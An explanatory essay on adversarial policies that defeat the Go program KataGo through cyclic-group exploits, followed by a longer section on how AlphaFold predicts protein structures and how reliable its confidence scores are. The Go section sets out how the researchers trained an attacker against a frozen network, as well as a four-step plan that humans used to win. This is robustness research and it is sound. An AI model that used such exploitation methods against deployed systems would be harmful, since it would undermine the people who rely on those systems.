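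David Wu published KataGo in 2019. It builds on AlphaGo Zero's method, but Wu added some handwritten knowledge, such as code that reads ladders. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimated KataGo's strength through a chain of comparisons with other programs. The chain begins with ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. That record is compatible with a true win rate as low as 83 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

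On this estimate, KataGo's rating is about 4,500 when it makes 512 visits, or trips down the search tree, per move. That is more than 600 points above the best human, who by the Elo formula would win about three of every 100 games against it.

### Groups, liberties and loops

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group, and the empty points next to them are the group's liberties. The opponent captures the group by filling its last liberty and then removes its stones.

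An eye is an empty point that a group surrounds. The opponent normally can't play there, because the new stone would have no liberties. A group with two separate eyes is alive, because the opponent would have to fill both and can't fill either one first. A group without two eyes can still survive by connecting to a living group or by capturing some of the stones around it. If it can do neither, players call it dead. They usually leave dead stones on the board, because using a move to capture them gains nothing.

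Sometimes two groups surround each other and neither has two eyes, so the first to run out of liberties is captured. If White's group has six liberties and Black's has eight, White's will be captured first unless White finds another way to save it at once. A player who miscounts White's liberties as twelve will think the group is safe and see no need to act.

A cyclic group is one that forms a closed loop around some of the opponent's stones. The stones inside are often dead, so the loop looks safe. But the opponent may surround the loop from the outside and start filling its liberties. The owner then has to capture the stones inside before the loop runs out of liberties. According to *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), this is easy because the stones inside have few liberties and cannot be defended. An amateur would almost always capture them in time.

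### Training an opponent against a fixed program

An adversarial policy is a way of playing trained to beat one particular opponent. Wang and colleagues trained theirs with a modified form of self-play. The attacker, a much smaller network that started with random parameters, played against a copy of KataGo whose parameters stayed fixed. It learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

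They also changed the attacker's tree search. In ordinary self-play, a program's search models the opponent as choosing moves the way the program itself would. When the attacker's search reached one of KataGo's turns, it instead ran KataGo's network and sampled a move from the resulting probabilities. The search could therefore find lines that work only because KataGo responds badly. This method requires running KataGo's network on any position, but not access to its parameters.

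A random network would lose every game against the full program and learn little. The attacker therefore started by playing early, weak versions of KataGo, which are public, and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose. Near the end of training, the researchers gradually increased KataGo's search to 131,072 visits per move.

The researchers' first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by exploiting what many Go players would call a technicality. A game ends when both players pass. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them, but under the computer rules used here, every stone left on the board counts. KataGo passed while some of the attacker's dead stones were still in KataGo's territory, so it got no points for that territory. KataGo had trained under these rules, yet in a sample of 250 games it estimated its chance of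 winning at above 99.5 per cent just before the pass that lost it the game.

The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early. The first attacker lost every game against this version, so the researchers repeated the training, and the new attacker found the cyclic group. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and about one million games compared with KataGo's 57 million.

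### Weak play that wins

In one game that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, KataGo plays Black and estimates its chance of winning at over 90 per cent before move 10. At move 20 the attacker, playing White, starts to build a small square group that any player would consider dead. Elsewhere it plays close to the edge and lets KataGo take the centre. From move 74 it slowly surrounds the black stones that enclose the square, and KataGo connects them into a loop. Until White's move 189, KataGo could save the loop with moves that someone who had played Go for a few months might find, but it plays elsewhere and loses the whole group and the game.

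In a typical game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 per cent until late on, then collapses, often one move before the capture.

The attacker's moves look weak, and most of them are. Its training rewarded only wins against KataGo, so it could give away any amount of territory as long as KataGo later lost a group large enough to make up for it. If an opponent saves the loop, the attacker has gained nothing to offset that territory. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat it as both Black and White. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its search still modelled human opponents as if they were KataGo, which put it at a disadvantage, but Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model would have helped much.

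An Elo scale can't represent these results. The attacker won 97.3 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. By the Elo formula, that would put it about 620 points above KataGo and more than 1,200 above the best human. On an Elo scale, a player who beats a strong opponent should also beat weaker ones. But the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and almost anyone who knows the game beats the attacker.

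Weaker play can even protect a program. As training went on, the attacks that worked on strong versions of KataGo began to fail against a very early version. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early version, like many human beginners, made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save the group under attack.

### More search helps, but not enough

If the network misjudges a position, tree search might be expected to correct it by looking further ahead. These are the attacker's results against the same KataGo network with different amounts of search:

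| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be roughly 58 to 84 per cent. Even so, the program loses most of its games with ten million visits per move, which take more than an hour on a good home computer.

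The search evaluates the position correctly only if it reaches the capture or comes close to it. If it stops earlier, it relies on the network's estimate, which rates the loop as safe. Wang and colleagues examined ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing mistake with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them.

But an attacker can train against deeper search too. In games against KataGo with 1,600 visits, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In games the fully trained attacker won against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

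### Other programs and a human attacker

The attacker trained only against KataGo, but it also won 8 of 132 games (6.1 per cent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 per cent) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player of beginner strength would normally win no games, which suggests that the flaw is not unique to KataGo.

The results of a human attacker are stronger evidence. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, studied records of the attacker's games and worked out the plan behind them:

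1. Build a small group and let the program surround it in a loop.
2. Surround the loop from the outside.
3. Make the capture certain before the program defends.
4. Meanwhile, keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

Playing without a computer's help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost always beat any opponent. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero even when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since repeated the attack against several programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

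Pelrine's four steps explain a pattern that a learned system discovered. The attacker's network is as opaque as any other, yet a person who read its games could describe its plan and use it in new positions, against programs the network had never played. The grandmasters' gains after studying AlphaZero were small enough that general practice could explain them, but general practice doesn't enable anyone to give a program like KataGo a nine-stone handicap and win. The plan may have been easier to extract because it exploits a single gross error, while AlphaZero's choices often depend on weighing many small advantages.

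### Why KataGo misjudges loops

To find out where the error arises, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differ by only one or two stones. The group forms a loop in one position, and the loop is broken in the other. They chose the stones so that the groups kept their liberties, the best moves stayed the same, and the score changed by at most a point, but KataGo's evaluation still changed dramatically.

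The researchers then compared the network's activations for the two positions, layer by layer. Each layer has 256 channels, each with one number for every point on the board. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 two or three channels differed across the whole board. The same channels stood out when they compared KataGo with a later version that had trained on cyclic positions. The channels did not react when the loop was already broken and the researchers moved a stone that made no difference to it.

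So these channels respond to something about loops. The experiments on Leela Chess Zero changed activations and observed the effect on its play. The researchers did not do this with KataGo, so they can't say that the channels cause the mistake. They note that the cause may lie in earlier layers.

Wu suggested a possible mechanism to them. To judge a group, the network has to pass information from stone to stone. In an ordinary group, which branches like a tree, the information reaches the ends and stops. In a loop, it comes back around, and the network may be unable to detect that it has already counted those stones. It could then evaluate a loop with six liberties as if it had twelve or more. Handwritten code supplies liberty counts as part of the network's input. This had reduced some earlier blunders with large groups but evidently did not prevent this one.

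### Attempts to repair the flaw

In December 2022 Wu began starting about 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won only 6 per cent of its games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, and it won 47 per cent of its games against the May 2023 version at 4,096 visits.

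Tseng's group, which included several of the same researchers, tested later versions and two other defences. These are the highest win rates they report for cyclic attackers trained against each network:

| Network | KataGo-style search, 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
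| Vision transformer | not reported | 78% |

(A later attacker, trained against the May 2024 network, won 35 per cent against the December 2023 one at 65,536 visits.)

The drop from 65 per cent losses for the first network to 56 per cent for the second does not show that the defence was improving, because the second network lost that often even with 16 times as much search. Wu had added positions from the first attack to the training in February 2024, and against the May network that attacker's win rate fell from 65 to 3 per cent at 4,096 visits. The researchers then trained a new attacker that builds a larger, longer loop. Its entire training, including that of the earlier attackers it built on, used 9 per cent of the computing power used to train the network it beat.

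Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to loops. An attacker they trained against the December 2023 network sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then needs to recapture one. The recapture would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which the superko rule forbids. This attacker won 91 per cent of its games at 512 visits, though more search largely stops it. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the experiments, a KataGo developer, presumably Wu, says the same shape is harmless in most games. The network's evaluation of these positions doesn't change when the superko rule does, so it has apparently never learned that the rule can matter there.

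#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, the researchers trained the original KataGo network from 2022 against the attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved network, and so on for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of its games against that round's attacker when given a search of 256 visits. It also kept its defences against earlier attackers.

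The defended network did not learn to defend loops in general. The last attacker in the series still won 42 per cent of its games at 65,536 visits. After using less than 5 per cent of the defended network's computing power, a separate attacker that had seen none of the intermediate versions won 81 per cent of its games at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. To a human, the different attackers' loops look much alike and are about equally easy to deal with.

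The defence also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The original network won 66 per cent of its games against the defended one when both used 4,096 visits, a gap of about 115 Elo points.

#### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other programs that lost to cyclic attacks almost certainly all use convolutional networks. The layers of these networks mostly combine each point with its near neighbours, so information about a distant part of a group has to travel through many layers. In a transformer, every point can receive information from every other point in a single layer. If loops confuse KataGo because information has to travel around them step by step, a transformer might not have this problem.

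Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program built on a vision transformer, a design first used to classify images. It learned from its own games, so it could not have copied the mistake from a convolutional program. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. With twice as many visits, it lost 78 per cent of its games to an attacker trained against it. Even the original attacker, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5 per cent of its games against it at 512 visits.

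This rules out convolution as the sole cause, though a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues mention a separate project in which a hybrid of the two designs handled cyclic positions better than a convolutional network but was still vulnerable. They now suspect self-play, because a program trained only against itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither side would choose.

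The KataGo developer's comments support this. Cyclic groups are rare in self-play, so the network sees too few to learn how they work, and what it learns from ordinary races between groups doesn't carry over well enough. The loops also vary widely in size, in their eyes and liberties, and in whether the group inside is dead or alive. On this account, each attacker exploits one or two of the many remaining mistakes, so a network that has learned to avoid those still makes the others.

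The developer's comments and the latest published attacks on KataGo both appear to date from 2024. In May of that year, the project began releasing stronger, larger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not test. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a successful attack on these networks or good evidence that they can withstand attacks.

### From average strength to reliability

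A match result is an average over the positions that occurred in the match. If a program plays 1,000 games against ordinary opponents and never loses a loop, one can be 95 per cent confident that it would lose a loop in fewer than about 3 of every 1,000 games against similar opponents. Against someone who builds a loop on purpose, the result depends on how often the program goes wrong once the loop is there, and 1,000 games without a loop provide no evidence about that.

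The same is true of a much longer record. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the flaw before them. A tablebase doesn't have this problem, because its proof covers every position, including those no sensible player would reach.

KataGo's users also had no explanations to check, only moves and numbers that were very good in ordinary positions. If Wu is right about the mechanism and KataGo had been able to output an explanation such as "this group is safe because it has twelve liberties", a beginner could have counted the liberties and found only six. A general description of how it judged groups would have been even more useful, because someone could have tested it on a loop before any program had lost one. Looking inside the network was no substitute for an explanation, because the researchers had to know that loops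 mattered before they could find the channels in layer 26 by comparing positions with and without a loop.

If KataGo had explained its moves, people would have had something to test besides its results. They could still have missed the flaw, because an explanation can sound right and leave out the step that fails.

Despite this flaw, KataGo's excellent record in ordinary positions is good evidence that a professional can rely on it to review a game against another human, since Wu considers cyclic groups very uncommon in normal play. Such a record is much weaker evidence where other people gain from a program's mistakes and can influence its inputs. Wang and colleagues give automated financial trading as an example of a field where similar failures could do serious harm.

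Another reply is that people have blind spots too. Professionals lose races between groups despite a lifetime of study, and nobody concludes that they can't play Go. Tseng and colleagues try to allow for this in their definition of a "human-robust" system. They imagine an observer with complete knowledge of the game, who can hand some of the system's decisions to a person of ordinary skill without hindsight. The system is human-robust if there is no point at which that person would consistently and intentionally do much better. A program can therefore make mistakes and still pass, as long as an ordinary player would have trouble avoiding them. None of the defended programs passes, because an amateur who took over in time would capture the stones inside the loop.

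The comparison with people is unfair to KataGo in one respect, because the attacker played about a million games against opponents that could not change, and nobody can do that to a professional. Perhaps a program with unlimited access to a frozen copy of a champion would also find an absurd way to win. But a real champion would notice the trick after a loss or two and start to watch for it, while the program on KGS lost 14 of 15 games to the same plan. Tseng and colleagues suggest that future programs could also update themselves while an attacker is looking for a weakness.

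## AlphaFold: accurate protein structures without reasons

Go players have to use one program to grade another, because nobody can look up the true value of a position. Biologists who use AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, can often check a prediction by measuring the protein's actual shape in a laboratory. But people mostly use AlphaFold to avoid that measurement, so they usually have to decide how far to trust a prediction without it.

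### From a sequence to a structure

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, which begins by searching databases for related proteins, those with similar sequences, from other organisms. It stacks the sequences in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one row for each sequence and one column for each position in the protein. If laboratories have measured the structures of any related proteins, it can use a few of those structures as templates.

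Related proteins help because amino acids that touch tend to evolve together. Suppose position 12 carries a negative charge, position 80 carries a positive one, and their attraction helps hold the protein together. A mutation that reverses one charge does damage unless a second mutation reverses the other. If many species have the original pair or both changes, and few have only one change, the two positions are probably neighbours in the folded protein, even though they are 68 places apart in the chain.

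The network keeps two tables of activations. One represents the sequence alignment. The other has an entry for every pair of positions in the protein, and each entry comes to describe how the two positions lie relative to each other. A series of 48 Evoformer blocks updates both tables. Each block adds information from the alignment table about which positions vary together to the pair table, and uses the pair table to adjust how it combines entries in the alignment table.

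The network also updates the pair table in triangles. If A is 5 ångströms (Å) from B and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 Å apart. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.) The designers arranged the computation so that the entries for AB and BC help to update the entry for AC, but they didn't write the distance rule itself into the network.

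A second part of the network, the structure module, turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts with all the pieces at the same point, then moves and turns them in several rounds. Neighbours in the chain don't have to stay joined, so the module can adjust one region without moving the rest. It also sets the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that distinguish one amino acid from another. The whole network then runs three more times, each time on its previous output. Finally, a conventional physics program repairs stretched bonds and overlapping atoms, but this doesn't make the structure more accurate.

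For training, Jumper and colleagues used structures that the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, had released by April 2018. The main quantity that training reduces is, in simplified form,

L = average over k and i of min(d, ‖xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ − yᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾‖).

Here xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ and yᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ are the predicted and measured positions of atom i relative to amino acid k, and d is a cap that keeps a few huge errors from dominating. The formula scores how close the atoms are to their measured positions and has no terms for electric charge, water or energy.

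The researchers also hid some entries of the alignment and trained the network to fill them in. They then used a first network to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and measured structures. This improved accuracy considerably, even though three quarters of the training examples were AlphaFold's own predictions.

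Accuracy falls steeply when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, but sequences beyond 100 add little. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network needs the related sequences to find roughly the right shape early on, but can refine that shape without them.

### AlphaFold 3 and its successors

AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, predicts the structures of proteins together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and ligands, which are small molecules, including many drugs, that bind to proteins. Older methods, called docking, fit a ligand into an existing protein structure. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs predict the protein and ligand structures together, so researchers call them co-folding models.

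*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) summarises the changes in AlphaFold 3. The program relies less on the alignment and treats all atoms alike, with no special handling of amino acids. It produces coordinates by diffusion. In training, it adds random noise to the atoms' measured positions and learns to remove it. To make a prediction, it starts with randomly placed atoms and removes noise step by step, so different starting positions can lead to different structures. Because the method works for any kind of atom, DeepMind could train it on nearly all the structures in the archive.

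On a standard set of protein–ligand complexes, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81 per cent of the ligands within 2 Å of the measured position, compared with 38 per cent for the best earlier program. When the programs were given the location of the binding site, AlphaFold 3 reached 93 per cent and a widely used physics-based docking program reached about 60 per cent. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* gives nearly the same figures for AlphaFold 3, but notes a persistent worry that test complexes may resemble ones in the training data.

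DeepMind at first kept AlphaFold 3's parameters confidential. According to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, scientists can now download them for some non-commercial uses, at the company's discretion. Other groups have built open equivalents, which outsiders can examine and retrain. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) explains that the developers of one of these, Boltz-2, released in June 2025, also trained it on 1.2 million measurements of how strongly ligands bind, which AlphaFold 3 doesn't predict. Boltz-2 can also apply simple physical rules while it removes noise, for example to push apart atoms that come too close. AlphaFold 3 remains better at predicting structure.

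### Predictions before the answer is known

The best-known evidence for AlphaFold comes from CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a contest held every two years since 1994. Laboratories tell the organisers about protein structures they are about to finish measuring. The organisers release only the sequences, and research groups submit predictions. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures. Nobody can tune a program to match a measurement that doesn't exist yet, so the contest rules out the most obvious ways of overestimating a program's accuracy.

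A common measure of accuracy is the root-mean-square deviation. The assessor lays the predicted structure over the measured one as closely as possible, measures how far each of n atoms is from its measured position (dᵢ), and computes √(Σdᵢ²/n). A single large error can dominate the result. If four atoms are off by 0.5 Å and a fifth by 5 Å, the deviation is about 2.3 Å. Jumper and colleagues therefore leave out the worst 5 per cent of positions.

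By this measure, AlphaFold 2's median error for the backbone of the chain was 0.96 Å in the 2020 contest, across 87 protein domains, which are compact units that fold more or less on their own. That error is smaller than the width of an atom. The next best group's was 2.8 Å. With side chains included, the errors were 1.5 Å for AlphaFold 2 and 3.5 Å for the next best group.

Contest targets are few, and laboratories choose them for their own reasons. Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold on structures that entered the archive after its training data ended. For 3,144 chains without a close relative in the training set, the median backbone error was 1.46 Å. This is somewhat worse than the contest result, partly because they compared whole chains rather than single domains, but it shows that AlphaFold's success wasn't limited to a few lucky targets.

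By the 2024 contest, single domains had become easy to predict. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that the groups missed no target's fold. Predictors still had difficulty with truncated sequences, irregular stretches, and proteins that change shape when they bind to a partner. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, also see hardly any room for improvement in the predicted backbones of single proteins.

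The CASP organisers chose harder categories for the 2026 round. CASP (2026) says the 2024 results suggested a plateau, and calls antibody-target complexes a major failure area for current methods. Predictions for ligands also often fell short of experimental accuracy, especially where little similar data existed. For RNA and DNA, learned systems were usually no better than older methods, and both failed badly without a related structure to work from.

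The 2026 conference opened in Rome on 30 November. That day, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, announced that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had taken several first places, including for single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel, then scores their candidates and picks the best. The report relies on the supercomputing centre's account and gives ranks without accuracies, so the team could have beaten its competitors without getting much closer to the measured antibody complexes than anyone did in 2024.

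### The model's own confidence

A contest tests at most a few hundred structures, but by 2022 DeepMind and its partners had released predictions for over 200 million sequences. That is roughly 2,000 for each of the 100,000 or so different proteins that laboratories had measured by 2021. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that experiments covered only 17 per cent of all amino acid positions in human proteins. The database has since grown to include almost two million confident predictions of protein complexes, according to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*.

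For nearly all of these proteins, the only available guide to a prediction's accuracy comes from AlphaFold itself. It provides two kinds of estimate.

The first is pLDDT, AlphaFold's estimate, from 0 to 100, of how accurate its prediction is around each amino acid. pLDDT is a prediction of another score, lDDT, which compares distances between neighbouring atoms in the predicted and measured structures. Suppose an amino acid has 20 neighbours, and the prediction gets 12 of the distances right to within 0.5 Å, 16 to within 1 Å, 18 to within 2 Å and all 20 to within 4 Å. Those shares are 60, 80, 90 and 100 per cent, and the lDDT is their average, 82.5. During training the true structure is known, so the network can learn to predict its own score. Biologists usually treat a pLDDT above 90 as very high confidence and one above 70 as a sign that the backbone is probably right.

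The second is the predicted alignment error, which covers pairs of amino acids. For amino acids i and j, it estimates how far j would be from its true position with the predicted and real structures aligned at i. Biologists can use it to estimate how well AlphaFold has placed two parts of the protein relative to each other.

For an imaginary protein of 400 amino acids, AlphaFold predicts two compact domains, at positions 1 to 150 and 191 to 400, with a groove between them that looks like a good place for a drug to bind. The pLDDT is about 93 in the first domain, 91 in the second and 45 in the stretch that links them. The predicted alignment error is 2 to 4 Å between positions in the same domain, but about 22 Å between positions in different domains.

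The shape of each domain is probably right. The link may be a flexible stretch with no fixed shape, for which a low score is appropriate, or AlphaFold may have failed to predict it. The large error between the domains means that their predicted relative position is close to arbitrary, so the groove may not exist. A biologist who looked only at the pLDDT would see two confidently predicted domains and could spend months designing a molecule for the gap between them. If the error had been 3 Å, the groove would have been a reasonable place to start.

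On average, pLDDT is well calibrated. Across 10,795 chains, Jumper and colleagues found that the best-fitting line was

lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17,

so chains with a pLDDT of 90 scored about 88.6. But the correlation between the two was 0.76, which means that pLDDT accounts for about 58 per cent of the variation in accuracy between chains. A good average leaves plenty of room for error in a single case, as it does with weather forecasts.

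AlphaFold's raw scores for contacts between proteins need correction before they can be read as probabilities. In *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026) correct them with isotonic calibration, which fits a non-decreasing curve that maps the scores to the share of predictions that met a given quality standard. The corrected score can then serve as the probability that a predicted contact meets that standard.

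### Comparison with crystals

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared predictions with experimental data more directly. In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, record how it scatters X-rays, and compute a map of where the electrons are. They then build a model of the atoms to fit the map. If they make a mistake, a prediction that differs from the published model may be right. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore compared predictions with maps they had computed without using the published models.

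The comparison covered 102 crystal structures with good maps. On average, the published models had a correlation of 0.86 with the maps, while the predictions had a correlation of 0.56. The maps had been computed with AlphaFold predictions as a starting point, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold. Where a prediction and a published model disagreed, the published model was usually better.

They also measured how far each amino acid's central carbon atom was from its position in the published model. As a yardstick, they compared pairs of structures of the same protein from differently packed crystals:

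| | Median distance | More than 2 Å away |
|---|---|---|
| pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| pLDDT 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| pLDDT 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in another crystal | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The pLDDT estimates accuracy among neighbouring amino acids, while the table compares positions after superimposing whole chains. The 10 per cent is therefore not quite the share of confident predictions that are wrong, though people often quote it that way. If AlphaFold gets two domains right but tilts one of them, every amino acid in the tilted domain may be more than 2 Å out of place, even though its surroundings are correct and its high pLDDT is justified. When Terwilliger and colleagues smoothly bent the predictions to remove such large-scale differences, the median deviation per structure fell from 1.0 to 0.4 Å. The pairs of crystal structures also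 had a median deviation of 0.4 Å after the same treatment.

The errors also come in clumps. Most positions are very close and a few are far off, so a confident prediction of 300 amino acids is more likely to be nearly perfect, or to have a whole region out of place, than to contain 30 scattered mistakes.

Some confident predictions are locally wrong. In a protein from a study of how corals make terpenes, AlphaFold gave positions 137 to 142 a pLDDT above 90, but the backbone there doesn't match the electron map, which the published model fits closely. In another case, two copies of a protein exchange parts, but AlphaFold predicted a single compact chain.

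Side chains are a more common problem. Among positions with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20 per cent of the predicted side chains differed substantially from the published model, and 7 per cent were clearly incompatible with the map. The corresponding figures for pairs of crystal structures were 6 and 2 per cent. The publications describing these proteins mentioned 733 amino acids by name, usually because they did something important, and the predicted side chains were clearly wrong for 53 of them (7 per cent). Side chains carry out much of a protein's chemistry, so one wrong side chain can lead to a wrong theory of how an enzyme works even when the overall shape is correct.

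The sample was small and favourable to AlphaFold. About 86 per cent of its amino acids had a pLDDT above 90, compared with 36 per cent in human proteins, where 42 per cent are below 70, so the figures for the lower bands rest on few cases. The sample also contained only proteins that form crystals, and a protein's structure in a crystal may differ from its structure in a cell.

### Has AlphaFold learned an energy function?

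Most proteins settle into the shape with the lowest free energy. A function that gave the energy of any shape would give anyone who understood it a physical explanation of why the protein folds as it does. AlphaFold's training contains no such function, but the network may have learned something equivalent. Jumper and colleagues note that it builds hydrogen bonds correctly although nobody gave it a score for them. It can also predict the structures of proteins that fold only around an iron-containing haem group, without being told that the haem is there. That success could instead come from having seen many similar proteins that contain haem.

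In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy using AlphaFold* (2022), James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov looked for a learned energy function in AlphaFold 2. They gave it a single protein sequence, with no related sequences, and a candidate structure in place of the usual template. Some candidates were nearly correct and others were plausible decoys. They removed the candidates' side chains so that the network's confidence would depend on whether the sequence suited the backbone, then ranked the candidates by that confidence. The ranking was at least as accurate as those of the best programs made for the purpose.

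*Protein Language Models and Structure Prediction*, a 2022 survey, reports the conclusion that AlphaFold has learned an accurate energy function and uses evolutionary information to find a shape with low energy. Information from related proteins tells AlphaFold roughly where to search among the possible shapes, and the energy function guides it from there to a shape with lower energy. This fits the observation that AlphaFold needs about 30 related proteins but gains little from hundreds more.

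The ranking experiment shows that the network can assess how well a sequence fits a backbone without evolutionary information, but not that it does so by estimating energy. An experienced furniture dealer can tell that a table has the wrong legs without calculating the load on them, and a network trained on 100,000 proteins might detect mismatches between sequence and backbone in a similar way.

In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (2022), Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane compared the intermediate structures of AlphaFold 2 and other programs with experimental data on how proteins fold. They found that a simple rule based on features such as the length of the chain predicted the course of folding better than the programs did. This need not contradict Roney and Ovchinnikov, who studied a different question. A program can have learned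 the right energy for each shape and still search for the lowest one by a route no real protein takes. AlphaFold, for example, starts with every amino acid at the same point. Outeiral and colleagues' result is therefore a reason not to use AlphaFold to study how proteins fold, but it is little evidence about whether AlphaFold has learned what a stable structure looks like.

Other researchers have started to examine the network's computations directly, as *Match and Correct* (2026) does for the Evoformer layers. A simpler test is to mutate the protein. If AlphaFold computes something like energy, its prediction should change when a mutation makes the old shape unfavourable. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared measured changes with those predicted by AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2. Both had limited accuracy, particularly for single mutations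 that strongly disturb the structure, where an energy function would be most useful.

### Proteins with two folds

Some proteins switch between two quite different structures, for example when conditions in the cell change. They are a good test of whether a program has learned an energy function or matches sequences to memorised structures. An energy function should rate both structures as favourable, while a program that relies on matching will tend to produce whichever structure was in its training data. *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations* describes how programs based on AlphaFold usually predict one of the two structures accurately and with confidence, but often fail to produce the other.

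Researchers have tried to obtain the second structure by giving AlphaFold fewer related sequences. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* explains that traces of the dominant fold usually outweigh those of the other, so a smaller alignment may let the weaker traces influence the prediction, with some loss of accuracy.

Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, combined more than 280,000 predictions from several versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3. The programs succeeded for 35 per cent of the fold-switching proteins whose structures were probably in the training data. For proteins outside the training data, they succeeded for one of seven, despite about as many further predictions. The researchers conclude that some of the successes come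 from memorised structures. With only seven proteins, the difference between 35 per cent and one in seven could easily be due to chance, so it isn't enough on its own to support this conclusion. A more troubling result is that AlphaFold 2's confidence scores tended to be higher for other predictions than for the correct second structure, because Roney and Ovchinnikov used those scores as their measure of energy.

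A cleaner test is to remove the second structure from the training data. Schafer and Porter (2024), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, did this with CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2's network that other researchers had trained on a smaller set of structures. They chose eight fold-switching proteins from six families, most of whose second structures were absent from CFold's training data. Out of thousands of predictions per protein, CFold got only one of these absent structures right with high confidence. It also produced structures that conflict with experiment and rated them more highly. This is good evidence that many of AlphaFold 2's successes with these proteins came from its training data, though CFold also had less data from which to learn general principles. The journal version of the paper narrows the claim in its title by adding the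 word "some".

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Predicting multiple conformations via sequence clustering and AlphaFold2* (2023), by Hannah Wayment-Steele and colleagues. They sorted a protein's relatives into groups of similar sequences and ran AlphaFold on each group. KaiB, a protein from the internal clock of bacteria, has two structures, and AlphaFold predicted one from some groups and the other from others. The researchers then used the method to find three mutations that should shift a version of KaiB towards its other structure, and a laboratory experiment confirmed the prediction. Memory of the two structures can't by itself explain how the program picked the right mutations, although an association between certain sequences and one of the structures might.

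Schafer, Porter and colleagues replied in *Sequence clustering confounds AlphaFold2* (2025) that choosing relatives at random works better than grouping them, and that the grouping method wrongly predicts that some single-fold relatives of KaiB switch folds. Wayment-Steele and colleagues have defended their method, and the disagreement is now mostly about what the groups contribute. The review *Fold-switching proteins* adds that current programs miss second structures even when the alignment clearly contains traces of them. An energy function should have helped the programs use those traces.

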